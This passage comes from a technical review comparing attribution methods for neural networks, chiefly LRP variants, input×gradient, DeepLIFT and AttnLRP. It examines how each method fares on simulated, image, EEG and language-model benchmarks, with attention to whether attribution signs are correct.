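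$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_p\, g(X_p) + \text{noise}.$$

The function $g$ is linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and other runs use binary features or features with several categories. Koenen and Wright trained 200 ReLU networks with three hidden layers for each setting, usually on twelve features. The networks explained about 91% of the variance when $g$ was linear, 75% when it was piecewise linear and 60% when it was discontinuous.

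Koenen and Wright also use a signed correlation as their score, but Mamalakis and colleagues calculate it across all the cells of one map, while Koenen and Wright correlate one feature's attributions with its true effects $\beta_j g(x_j)$ across 1,000 test cases. This removes most of the influence of the baseline. For a linear effect, input×gradient should return $\beta x$ and a Shapley value should return $\beta x$ minus its average, and both correlate perfectly with the truth.

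Like the correlation in the climate benchmark, this score does not detect sign errors caused by a constant shift, but it penalises a rule for mixing signs. If a feature with a linear effect is normally distributed around zero, replacing its negative attributions with zero gives a correlation of about 0.86 with the truth, and replacing them with their absolute values reduces the correlation to 0.

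The αβ-rule did poorly. It captured linear effects moderately well, but its attributions were close to guessing for effects with jumps and for some encodings of categories. Koenen and Wright do not give the value of α for these runs, so the results are evidence against weighting positive and negative contributions unequally, but not specifically against the positive-only rule.

They did apply the positive-only rule in an illustration with the outcome $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and they report that it set the negative attributions to zero. In the climate task, the rule instead mixed negative features in with the positive ones. The results may differ because the illustration is nearly linear, and the rule drops negative features in a linear model. The illustration's outcome also averages 3.4, so negative predictions, which would have reversed the sign of every attribution, are rare.

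The z-rule, which equals input×gradient in these networks, came close to the best methods for linear effects. With standardised inputs, it also did well for piecewise linear effects, which is consistent with its result in the climate task. For effects with jumps, its correlations were only moderate, even when the effects were strong. A function with a jump is flat on both sides of it, so the slope at the input is near zero however much the jump contributed. Integrated Gradients includes that contribution because its path from the baseline to the input crosses the jump.

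The z-rule also clearly got the sign wrong for binary features with weak effects, coded as 0 and 1, where its attributions correlated negatively with the truth. The network is trained only on these two values, so nothing forces its slope at 1 to match the difference between its outputs at 0 and 1. The slope can be negative even when the feature raises the output. Koenen and Wright suspect that this kind of irregular behaviour around the two values caused the error. Giving each category its own column, a common encoding, corrected the problem for features with four categories.

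Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with the data average as the baseline, had high correlations for every type of effect. Methods that approximate Shapley values were slightly better for weak and medium effects. DeepLIFT RevealCancel and the version of Deep SHAP that builds on it gave the best results for binary and categorical features.

Koenen and Wright then tested whether the methods could identify which features affected the outcome. They simulated twenty features, only ten of which did, ranked them by absolute attribution, and counted how many of those ten ranked in the top ten. The plain gradient, which had failed at attribution, was nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features, and the z-rule did worse. This is because an irrelevant feature has a gradient near zero everywhere, whereas an important feature can have a contribution of zero in a particular case if its value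 equals the baseline. The gradient therefore helps find the features a network uses, although it doesn't show whether they raised or lowered a particular output.

Other researchers have reported that explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most. Koenen and Wright attribute most of this disagreement to differences in baselines. In their example, $X_2$ has an average of 2 and contributes its own value, so it often looks important relative to zero even though its typical contribution relative to the average is zero. Both results are correct, but ranking features by absolute value makes the difference in baseline look like a disagreement between methods. With standardised inputs and common encodings, all the methods except the gradients and the αβ-rule mostly agreed on how a feature's contribution varied from case to case.

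These simulations contain no correlated features or interactions. They confirm that the αβ-rule is a poor choice for signed attributions, but they can't reproduce the disagreement between the slope and the path seen in the Lorenz system.

### Simulated brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity at many points on the scalp. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated one-second EEG recordings from 62 channels and placed a known signal in background noise. Networks had to identify when the signal occurred, which frequencies it contained, or which half of the brain it came from. Each network had six convolutional layers and a dense layer before the output.

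They compared twelve methods. The only LRP rule they name is the ε-rule, whose results were very similar to those of input×gradient, and they tested neither the positive-only rule nor Deep Taylor decomposition. For timing and frequency, they measured the share of relevance that fell within the true signal:

| Task | Highest scores | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| timing | DeepLIFT, then LRP and input×gradient | Grad-CAM, which uses only the last convolutional layer, was too coarse |
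| frequency | DeepLIFT, then LRP and input×gradient | many other methods also scored well |
| side of the brain | Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM | Grad-CAM's score fell fastest in very noisy data |

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal ran DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference. Ancona and colleagues proved that, with this reference, the simpler version of DeepLIFT equals input×gradient in a ReLU network without biases. If the study used that version, DeepLIFT's small lead probably comes from how it treats biases and has little to do with the sign.

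The scores don't test whether attributions have the right sign. The ground truth is a mask that marks where the signal is, and each recording contains only one kind of signal, so there is no planted evidence against a class. Two of the four timing classes have a downward deflection in voltage and the other two have an upward one, but a downward deflection is still evidence for its class, so its correct attribution is positive.

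Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal do not say whether they took absolute values before calculating the share of relevance, which could greatly affect the result. Suppose a map has a relevance of $+3$ inside the signal and $+2$ and $-2$ outside it. With signed values, the values outside cancel and the signal's share is $3/3$, or 100%. With absolute values, it is $3/7$, or 43%.

The study adds evidence on methods that discard negative values. Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution, a similar method that passes only positive values back through each ReLU, failed its randomisation test because their maps stayed much the same when the weights or training labels were replaced with random ones. DeepLIFT, LRP and input×gradient passed. The plain gradient also failed, although it had passed the original randomisation test on photographs, so a method can fail this test without discarding negative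 values.

### Background that helps the network

In statistics, a suppressor variable is an input that improves a prediction even though it has no association with the answer on its own, such as a background that reveals the lighting. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) argue in *XAI-TRIS* that an explanation should give such an input no importance.

This differs from the definition of attribution in the benchmarks so far. Suppose the signal is $s = 1$ and the noise is $n$. The first input records both, $x_1 = s + n$, and the second records only the noise, $x_2 = n$. A network that computes $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ recovers the signal exactly. Its output is 1 whatever the noise is, but the attributions change:

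| Rule | $x_1$, $x_2$ for $n = 2$ | Share of absolute relevance on $x_1$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ for $n = -2$ | Share of absolute relevance on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 3, −2 | 60% | −1, 2 | 33% |
| positive-only rule | 1, 0 | 100% | 0, 1 | 0% |

Relative to zero, the z-rule describes the network correctly in both cases. By Clark and colleagues' standard, it is wrong both times, because $x_2$ should get no attribution. By the same standard, the positive-only rule is correct when the noise is positive and completely wrong when it is negative. So dropping negative contributions does not solve the suppressor problem, though it can appear to in a single example.

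Clark and colleagues built their benchmark from 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each version of the task. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks, which are hard to see in some versions. In the simplest task, each class has one shape in a fixed place. Other tasks multiply the shape with the background, move and rotate it, or show both shapes and define the class by whether their brightness has the same sign. The background is uncorrelated noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a background pixel then carries information about the noise inside a nearby shape.

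They trained a linear model, a dense network and a convolutional network, and tested sixteen methods, including Deep Taylor decomposition, which none of the other three studies included. They ran it and LRP with the default settings of software libraries. For LRP, the default is probably the ε-rule, since the EEG study used the same library.

The benchmark's scores use absolute values, so they can't show whether Deep Taylor decomposition loses the sign. One score is the share of importance that falls on the shapes, and another measures how far the importance would have to move to match them. Clark and colleagues do not single out Deep Taylor decomposition in their discussion of the results. Signed ground truth would be easy to define for the simplest task, where the two shapes are evidence for opposite classes, but harder when the class depends on the two shapes together, because neither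 shape is then evidence for a class on its own.

No method was best overall. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases, as Clark and colleagues had expected. PatternAttribution and the related PatternNet, whose designers wanted to solve the suppressor problem, did well in the linear task and best when both shapes appeared in fixed places, but worse when the shapes moved. For moving shapes and for pairs of shapes on smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that never used the network beat nearly every explanation method.

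When a score rewards only the right location, a map can do well by outlining whatever stands out in the image, as the edge detector's success shows. The positive-only rule can produce such maps because, in a deep network, its pattern barely depends on the class. It could therefore do well on this benchmark and still have the problems that the signed tests found.

### Comparing the rankings

The studies that scored signed values broadly agree with the climate benchmark about the rules that favour positive contributions. In the Lorenz system, applying a positive-only rule in a single layer moved the attributions away from those of input×gradient. In the simulated tables, the αβ-rule performed worst among the LRP rules. Neither study repeats the benchmark exactly, because neither scored signed attributions from the positive-only rule applied in every layer.

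The z-rule's rank changes more. It matches the best methods when effects are linear or piecewise linear and zero is a sensible baseline. It falls behind when effects have jumps, when variables interact, or when the inputs are not centred. Methods that have an adjustable baseline and account for the whole change from it, such as Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP, work better in those cases.

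Network depth explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. The ε-rule did well on the EEG networks, which had six convolutional layers, while the equivalent input×gradient was noisy on the circles and squares with only three. The different scoring methods probably explain part of this. Noise inside a shape lowers the correlation with the true value of each pixel, but it doesn't lower the share of relevance within a region as long as most of the relevance is in the right place.

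The effect of scoring is clearest for the plain gradient, which did about as well as guessing when Koenen and Wright scored signed contributions and almost perfectly when they used absolute values to find the important features.

None of these studies confirms composite LRP's first place on the circles and squares. A fair repetition would need images with evidence for and against a class, a signed score, and a convolutional network from another group.

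| Study | Data | Network | LRP rules tested | Signed score? | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs and colleagues | states of the Lorenz-63 system | ReLU, three hidden dense layers | ε-rule; positive-only rule and γ-rule in one layer each | yes, alongside absolute scores | each family against its own reference |
| Koenen and Wright | simulated tables with additive effects | ReLU, three hidden dense layers | z-rule, ε-rule, αβ-rule; positive-only rule in an illustration | yes for contributions, but blind to constant shifts; no for finding important features | Shapley-based methods and DeepLIFT RevealCancel for contributions; Deep SHAP and gradients for finding important features |
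| Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal | simulated EEG | ReLU, six convolutional layers and one hidden dense layer | ε-rule | no, location only | DeepLIFT, then LRP and input×gradient; Grad-CAM for the side of the brain |
| Clark and colleagues | shapes on noise or photographs | linear model, dense network, convolutional network | LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition with default settings | no, absolute values | none overall |

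## Deletion, localisation and language-model tests on real data

The simulated studies did not confirm composite LRP's first place on the circles and squares. Tests on photographs provide more evidence about that ranking, and tests on sentences show how LRP performs in language models. But nobody knows how much each pixel or word contributed to these outputs, so researchers have to score the attributions indirectly, and most of the scores reveal little about signs.

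### Which tests can detect a wrong sign

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions and records the output after each removal. If the attributions are good, the output should fall quickly when the highest-ranked features are removed first and stay high when the lowest-ranked are removed first. A localisation test measures how much of the relevance falls on the object that the class refers to. A leave-one-out test removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does, and compares the change in the output with that feature's attribution.

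The earlier network that computes $2x_1 - x_2$ for non-negative inputs shows what deletion can detect. At $x = (2, 1)$ its output is 3. Suppose it also has a third input that it doesn't use. The true contributions are $(4, -1, 0)$, and the positive-only rule gives $(2, 1, 0)$. Removing the features one by one produces these outputs:

| Order of removal | Correct map | Positive-only map |
|---|---|---|
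| highest attribution first | 3, −1, −1, 0 | 3, −1, 0, 0 |
| lowest attribution first | 3, 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 4, 0 |

When the lowest-ranked feature is removed first, the correct map does better from the first step, because removing $x_2$ raises the output to 4. When the highest-ranked feature is removed first, both maps start with $x_1$ and differ only after the second removal. A test that stops after the first removal would give them the same score. So would a test that ranks features by absolute value, since both maps then give the same order.

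Localisation tests have a different limitation. Suppose a map for "dog" has a relevance of $+6$ on the dog, $-4$ on a cat and $+1$ on the background. If the score counts only positive relevance, the dog's share is $6/7$. A map that leaves the cat blank gets the same score, but a map that gives the cat $+4$ gets $6/11$. The test can therefore detect a rule that counts opposing evidence as supporting evidence, but not one that drops it. It also misses any sign error inside the dog.

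Leave-one-out is the most direct test of sign, if the comparison keeps the signs. In the small network it returns the true contributions, $4$, $-1$ and $0$. But the positive-only map correlates with them at 0.76, so a fairly high correlation doesn't rule out a sign error. Leave-one-out can also miss features that can substitute for each other, as it did in the auction, where removing the losing bid changed nothing.

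### Relevance inside the object's box

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used localisation to test whether composite LRP deserved its popularity, which until then had rested on how the maps looked. They compared LRP rules on two image classifiers, CaffeNet and VGG-16. They used about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007 for CaffeNet, many of which show several kinds of object, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet for VGG-16, each labelled with one class. People had drawn boxes around the objects in both collections.

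The score is the share of positive relevance inside the box, and a weighted version gives more credit for small objects:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{tot}}$ are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. A map that spreads relevance evenly has a $\mu_w$ of 1.

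The localisation score makes sense only if the networks base their decisions on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the background with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially when the object was small. This supports the assumption on average, but if a network recognises boats partly by the water, a faithful map would still get a lower localisation score.

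| Method | Pascal VOC, $\mu_w$ | Pascal VOC, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| composite LRP (α = 2) with the flat rule | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| composite LRP (α = 1) | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| composite LRP (α = 1) with the flat rule | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| composite LRP (α = 2) | 2.475 | 0.504 | unclear | unclear |
| z-rule | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
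| Guided Backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| αβ-rule (α = 2) | 1.843 | 0.452 | unclear | unclear |
| positive-only rule | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| evenly spread relevance | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The unclear entries come from a labelling error. Two ImageNet rows, with $\mu_w$ values of 1.797 and 1.702, have the same label. One of them is probably composite LRP with α = 2.

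Composite LRP performed clearly best on Pascal VOC, followed by the z-rule, and the positive-only rule was the worst method tested. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain that the αβ-rule scores lower on this dataset because it highlights every object whatever the class, including those outside the bounding box.

On ImageNet, the ranking of the z-rule and the positive-only rule reversed. Highlighting everything conspicuous is usually enough there, because the typical object fills about half of the image and is hard to miss. VGG-16 is also deeper than CaffeNet, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the z-rule's lower score to noisier gradients. Composite LRP's lead depends partly on the weighting. Without it, the positive-only rule scored 0.699, compared with 0.690 for the composite version with α = 1.

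The evidence for composite LRP is therefore strongest for images that contain several objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also claim that it assigns negative relevance precisely to features that contradict the class. Their example maps do show this. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, each animal receives negative relevance for the other's class. But the scores don't include negative relevance, so only a handful of pictures support this claim.

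### How large γ should be

The γ-rule can also reduce noise, but it requires choosing a value for γ. Pahde (2023) observed in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that hardly anyone had studied how to find the best parameters for explanation methods. The common setting is 0.25, but on some networks much larger values do better in deletion tests.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, explain why a small γ can be harmful. Suppose the positive contributions to a neuron add up to $P$ and the negative ones to $-N$. The γ-rule then divides by

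$$(1 + \gamma)P - N,$$

which is zero when $\gamma = N/P - 1$. For a neuron with $P = 1$ and $N = 11$, this happens at exactly $\gamma = 10$, and nearby values produce enormous relevances. If a ReLU follows directly, the neuron is off and carries no relevance, so the problem doesn't arise. Many newer networks also have layers without a ReLU, where it can. The proof that relevances stay within limits requires $\sqrt{\gamma} > N/P$ at every neuron that has positive contributions, which in this example means γ above 121.

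The supplement to Binder and colleagues' 2026 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR contains deletion curves for ResNet-50 and two newer classifiers, EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-Tiny. The curves are averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, with the most relevant parts removed first. They became worse when γ was too low or when β in the αβ-rule was too high. In an example from SwinV2-Tiny, $\gamma = 10$ was too low and $\gamma = 1000$ was suitable.

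At $\gamma = 1000$, the rule is almost the positive-only rule. In the small network, it would give $x_2$ a relevance of $+0.999$, although the true contribution is $-1$. A deletion test that removes the most relevant features first can still favour such a setting, because lower noise improves the top of the ranking and the lost signs mostly affect the bottom. The result is therefore good evidence for using a large $\gamma$ to find the most important parts of an image, but it doesn't show that the rule can identify what lowered the score.

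The theory in the same study concerns stability. For a network with $n$ layers, Binder and colleagues prove that the αβ-rule's relevances, for an output scaled to 1, lie within a range of width

$$2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} \quad \text{if } \beta > 0,$$

and of width 1 if $\beta = 0$. With ten layers and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 786,432. These are worst cases, but they show how much room negative relevance gives the numbers to grow. Neither limit depends on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding limit for gradients does.

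To measure stability, they averaged maps over 25 to 100 altered copies of an image and compared two of these averages. On ResNet-50, after rescaling the maps to equal length, the two averages for the gradient differed 2.1 to 3.1 times as much as those for the positive-only rule. Compared with the αβ-rule with $\beta = 1$, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.3. Most of the gain in stability on this network therefore disappeared once the rule included negative relevance. These measurements don't test faithfulness, and a stable map can still be wrong.

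### Relevance as a two-player game

Gibaru and Nyiri could interpret the positive-only rule, but not the signed rules, as a random walk. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends the interpretation to the signed rules by adding a second player. A game piece starts at the output and moves back through the network, one layer at a time. The player whose turn it is chooses the next connection, and the turn passes to the opponent whenever the piece crosses a connection with a negative weight.

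For an input feature $i$, let $\Gamma_i^+$ be the total weight of the paths that arrive with the first player to move, and $\Gamma_i^-$ the total for the opponent. The study proves that, in a ReLU network, the αβ-rule gives

$$R_i = f(x)\,\bigl(\Gamma_i^+ - \Gamma_i^-\bigr).$$

The parameters α and β weight the positive and negative connections. With $\beta = 0$, paths through negative connections have no weight, so the opponent never gets a turn and $\Gamma_i^-$ is zero. This restates the earlier proof of sign inheritance. A related game, with different rules for stopping and choosing connections, produces the gradient, which is also a difference between two non-negative totals.

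The game also suggests new rules. Normally a player chooses connections in proportion to their contributions. A "temperature" τ changes this by raising each contribution to the power $1/\tau$, so a low temperature concentrates relevance on the strongest paths. For example, positive contributions of 3 and 1 have shares of 75% and 25% at $\tau = 1$, but 90% and 10% at $\tau = 0.5$.

The proof doesn't show that the αβ-rule gets the signs right. The game reproduces whatever attributions the chosen α and β produce, including the errors in the earlier examples, and according to the study, a network doesn't determine which game to play.

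### Passing relevance through attention

Most language models, and many recent image classifiers, are transformers. They divide the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image. An attention layer passes information between tokens. For each token, it compares that token's "query" with every token's "key" to get scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the tokens' "values". The usual LRP rules don't cover this step because it multiplies weights and values that both depend on the input.

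One solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. The layer is then linear, and relevance flows back only through the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that this doesn't explain why the network attended to one token rather than another. Their method, AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the attention weights.

AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the value and the attention weight each get half. The weight's half then has to pass through the softmax. The rule for this step uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input, which amounts to input×gradient for that layer. For a score $a_k$ and its attention weight $s_k$, it gives

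$$R(a_k) = a_k \Bigl( R(s_k) - s_k \sum_l R(s_l) \Bigr).$$

From the scores, relevance continues to the queries and keys.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, which become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and values of $3$ and $-1$. The layer's output is $2.19 - 0.27 = 1.92$. If that output is what we want to explain, the two methods give:

| Relevance of | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| value of token 1 | 2.19 | 1.10 |
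| value of token 2 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| score of token 1 | – | 0.79 |
| score of token 2 | – | −0.39 |

Both methods keep the sign. AttnLRP also gives negative relevance to the second token's score, because more attention to that token would have lowered the output. The scores' relevances add up to less than the half they received. The softmax absorbs the rest, much as a bias would, since it produces positive weights even when all scores are zero.

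Achtibat and colleagues place their method within Deep Taylor decomposition but keep only the Taylor expansion and drop Montavon and colleagues' requirement that relevance be non-negative.

An earlier transformer method, presented in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), also builds on Deep Taylor decomposition. It assigns relevance within each layer and passes it through attention and skip connections. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the method weights each attention value by both its gradient and its relevance. Since relevance is roughly the attention value times its gradient, the result approximates the relevance squared, which is never negative. On this account, the final map can't distinguish a token that lowered the score from one that raised it. Achtibat and colleagues say explicitly that a simpler follow-up by Chefer's group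 can only give positive attributions and ignores counteracting evidence.

### Image tests on a transformer

*Playing the Network Backward* compares these methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. The test used 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines, which test localisation more strictly than boxes do. For each method with adjustable settings, the researchers chose the version that located objects best on 50 other images. The deletion score covers the removal of the most relevant 20% of the image, and lower is better.

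| Method | Share of relevance on the object | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| Smooth Gradient | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.615 | 7.60 |
| γ-rule (γ = 2) | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| αβ-rule adapted by the game | 0.711 | 7.48 |

AttnLRP and the γ-rule beat the gradient methods on both measures. The ordinary αβ-rule only tied with Smooth Gradient, which needs 50 backward passes instead of one. Chefer and colleagues' method located objects well but did worse than Smooth Gradient in the deletion test.

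The two kinds of test gave conflicting results for the adapted αβ-rule, which uses a low temperature and reduces the influence of unstable attention scores. These changes raised the share of relevance on the object from 0.509 to 0.711, the highest of any method, but made the deletion score worse. The researchers acknowledge that sharper maps can leave out evidence outside the object that the network used.

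On two convolutional networks, the adapted rule again located objects best, scoring 0.685 on VGG-16 and 0.719 on ResNet-50. The standard LRP rules did better in deletion, where the ε-rule did best on VGG-16 and the γ-rule on ResNet-50. Gibaru and Nyiri had found that the z-rule did little better than chance on VGG-16, so the size of ε may matter. A larger ε suppresses weak and noisy relevance.

The results don't show that one γ is best for all models either. A value of 2 worked well on ViT-B/16, but 10 was too low in Binder and colleagues' SwinV2-Tiny example. The comparison doesn't show which of these settings is better at getting signs right, because it covers only the top of the ranking and the position of the object.

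### Finding the subject of a verb

Sentences are a better test of signs, because grammar determines which word should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 29,000 natural sentences of this kind. They explained the predicted verb form's score minus the other form's score, so a positive attribution means that a token raised the predicted form's score relative to the other's.

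They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2, using only sentences where the model chose the right form. Besides AttnLRP, they tested the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions through the attention layers but not through the other layers. They didn't adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-ranked tokens belonged to the subject:

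| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| input×gradient | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
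| random attributions | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The plain gradient tied with AttnLRP on BERT base and scored slightly higher on the mean reciprocal rank of the best-placed subject token, 0.718 against 0.705. On LLaMA, the gradient was barely better than random, and AttnLRP was easily the best. ALTI-Logit was the best method on GPT-2, where LRP with constant attention also beat AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the ranking changes so much between models with similar components.

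The equality between the z-rule and input×gradient doesn't carry over to transformers. Arras and colleagues prove that LRP with constant attention equals input×gradient in a modified network. This network produces the same output but treats some quantities as fixed when computing the gradient, including the attention weights and the standard deviations used to rescale activations. On GPT-2 small, treating these quantities as fixed raised the score from 0.262, slightly below random, to 0.738. So LRP can avoid much of the noise in a transformer without discarding negative relevance.

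Arras and colleagues also tried to score signs directly. Their per-token accuracy expects a positive attribution for every subject token, and zero or a negative one for every other token. Random attributions get 0.50. Input×gradient scored between 0.50 and 0.61, AttnLRP between 0.33 and 0.41, and LRP with constant attention between 0.23 and 0.45. (Their text names the plain gradient as the best method, but their figures show that it was input×gradient.)

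LRP scores poorly here, but Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is unsuitable because words outside the subject can also help to predict the verb. In "The keys on these tables are", the words "these" and "tables" are plural and may push the model towards "are", so positive attributions for them could be correct. Arras and colleagues also tested the size of the plain gradient, which is always positive. It scored 0.04 on BERT, 0.15 on GPT-2 and 0.13 on LLaMA. These scores are roughly the shares of tokens that belong to the subject, because an all-positive map gets only the subject tokens right.

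A fairer test would use nouns that disagree with the subject in number. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the singular "cabinet" may push the model towards "is". Replacing it with "cabinets" would show whether it does. If it does, a good method should give "cabinet" a negative attribution. The positive-only rule would fail this test whenever the score difference is positive, while LRP with signed rules could pass.

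### Comparison with leaving a token out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, judged LRP against the effect of removing an input. Measuring that effect takes a lot of compute, because a large model must be run once for every removed token. LRP could replace these runs with much less compute if the two methods agreed, but the researchers identify two reasons why they may not.

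AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. You et al. prove that the result depends on how a program arranges the calculation, even when the function stays the same. Linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, multiplies a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Computing $(qk)v$ gives $v$ half of the relevance and $q$ and $k$ a quarter each, while computing $q(kv)$ gives $q$ half and $k$ and $v$ a quarter each.

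This can change the sign of a token's total relevance. Suppose a token supplies the key and value in one product with relevance $+4$, and the query in another with relevance $-6$:

| Calculation | From the product with +4 | From the product with −6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(qk)v$ | +3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| $q(kv)$ | +2 | −3 | −1 |

Removing a token changes both programs' outputs equally, so leave-one-out gives the same result for both. Unless the token has no effect, at least one of the two attributions must therefore have the wrong sign by that standard. AttnLRP allows negative relevance, but that alone doesn't make its signs reliable.

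The other possible reason is the rule for the softmax. You and colleagues examined this using CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax. They conclude that errors in the softmax step and the dependence on how products are grouped may together keep LRP from matching leave-one-out. Achtibat and colleagues had rejected CP-LRP as less faithful, partly because AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete tokens. Those tests change many tokens together, while leave-one-out changes one at a time, so when tokens interact, a method can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.
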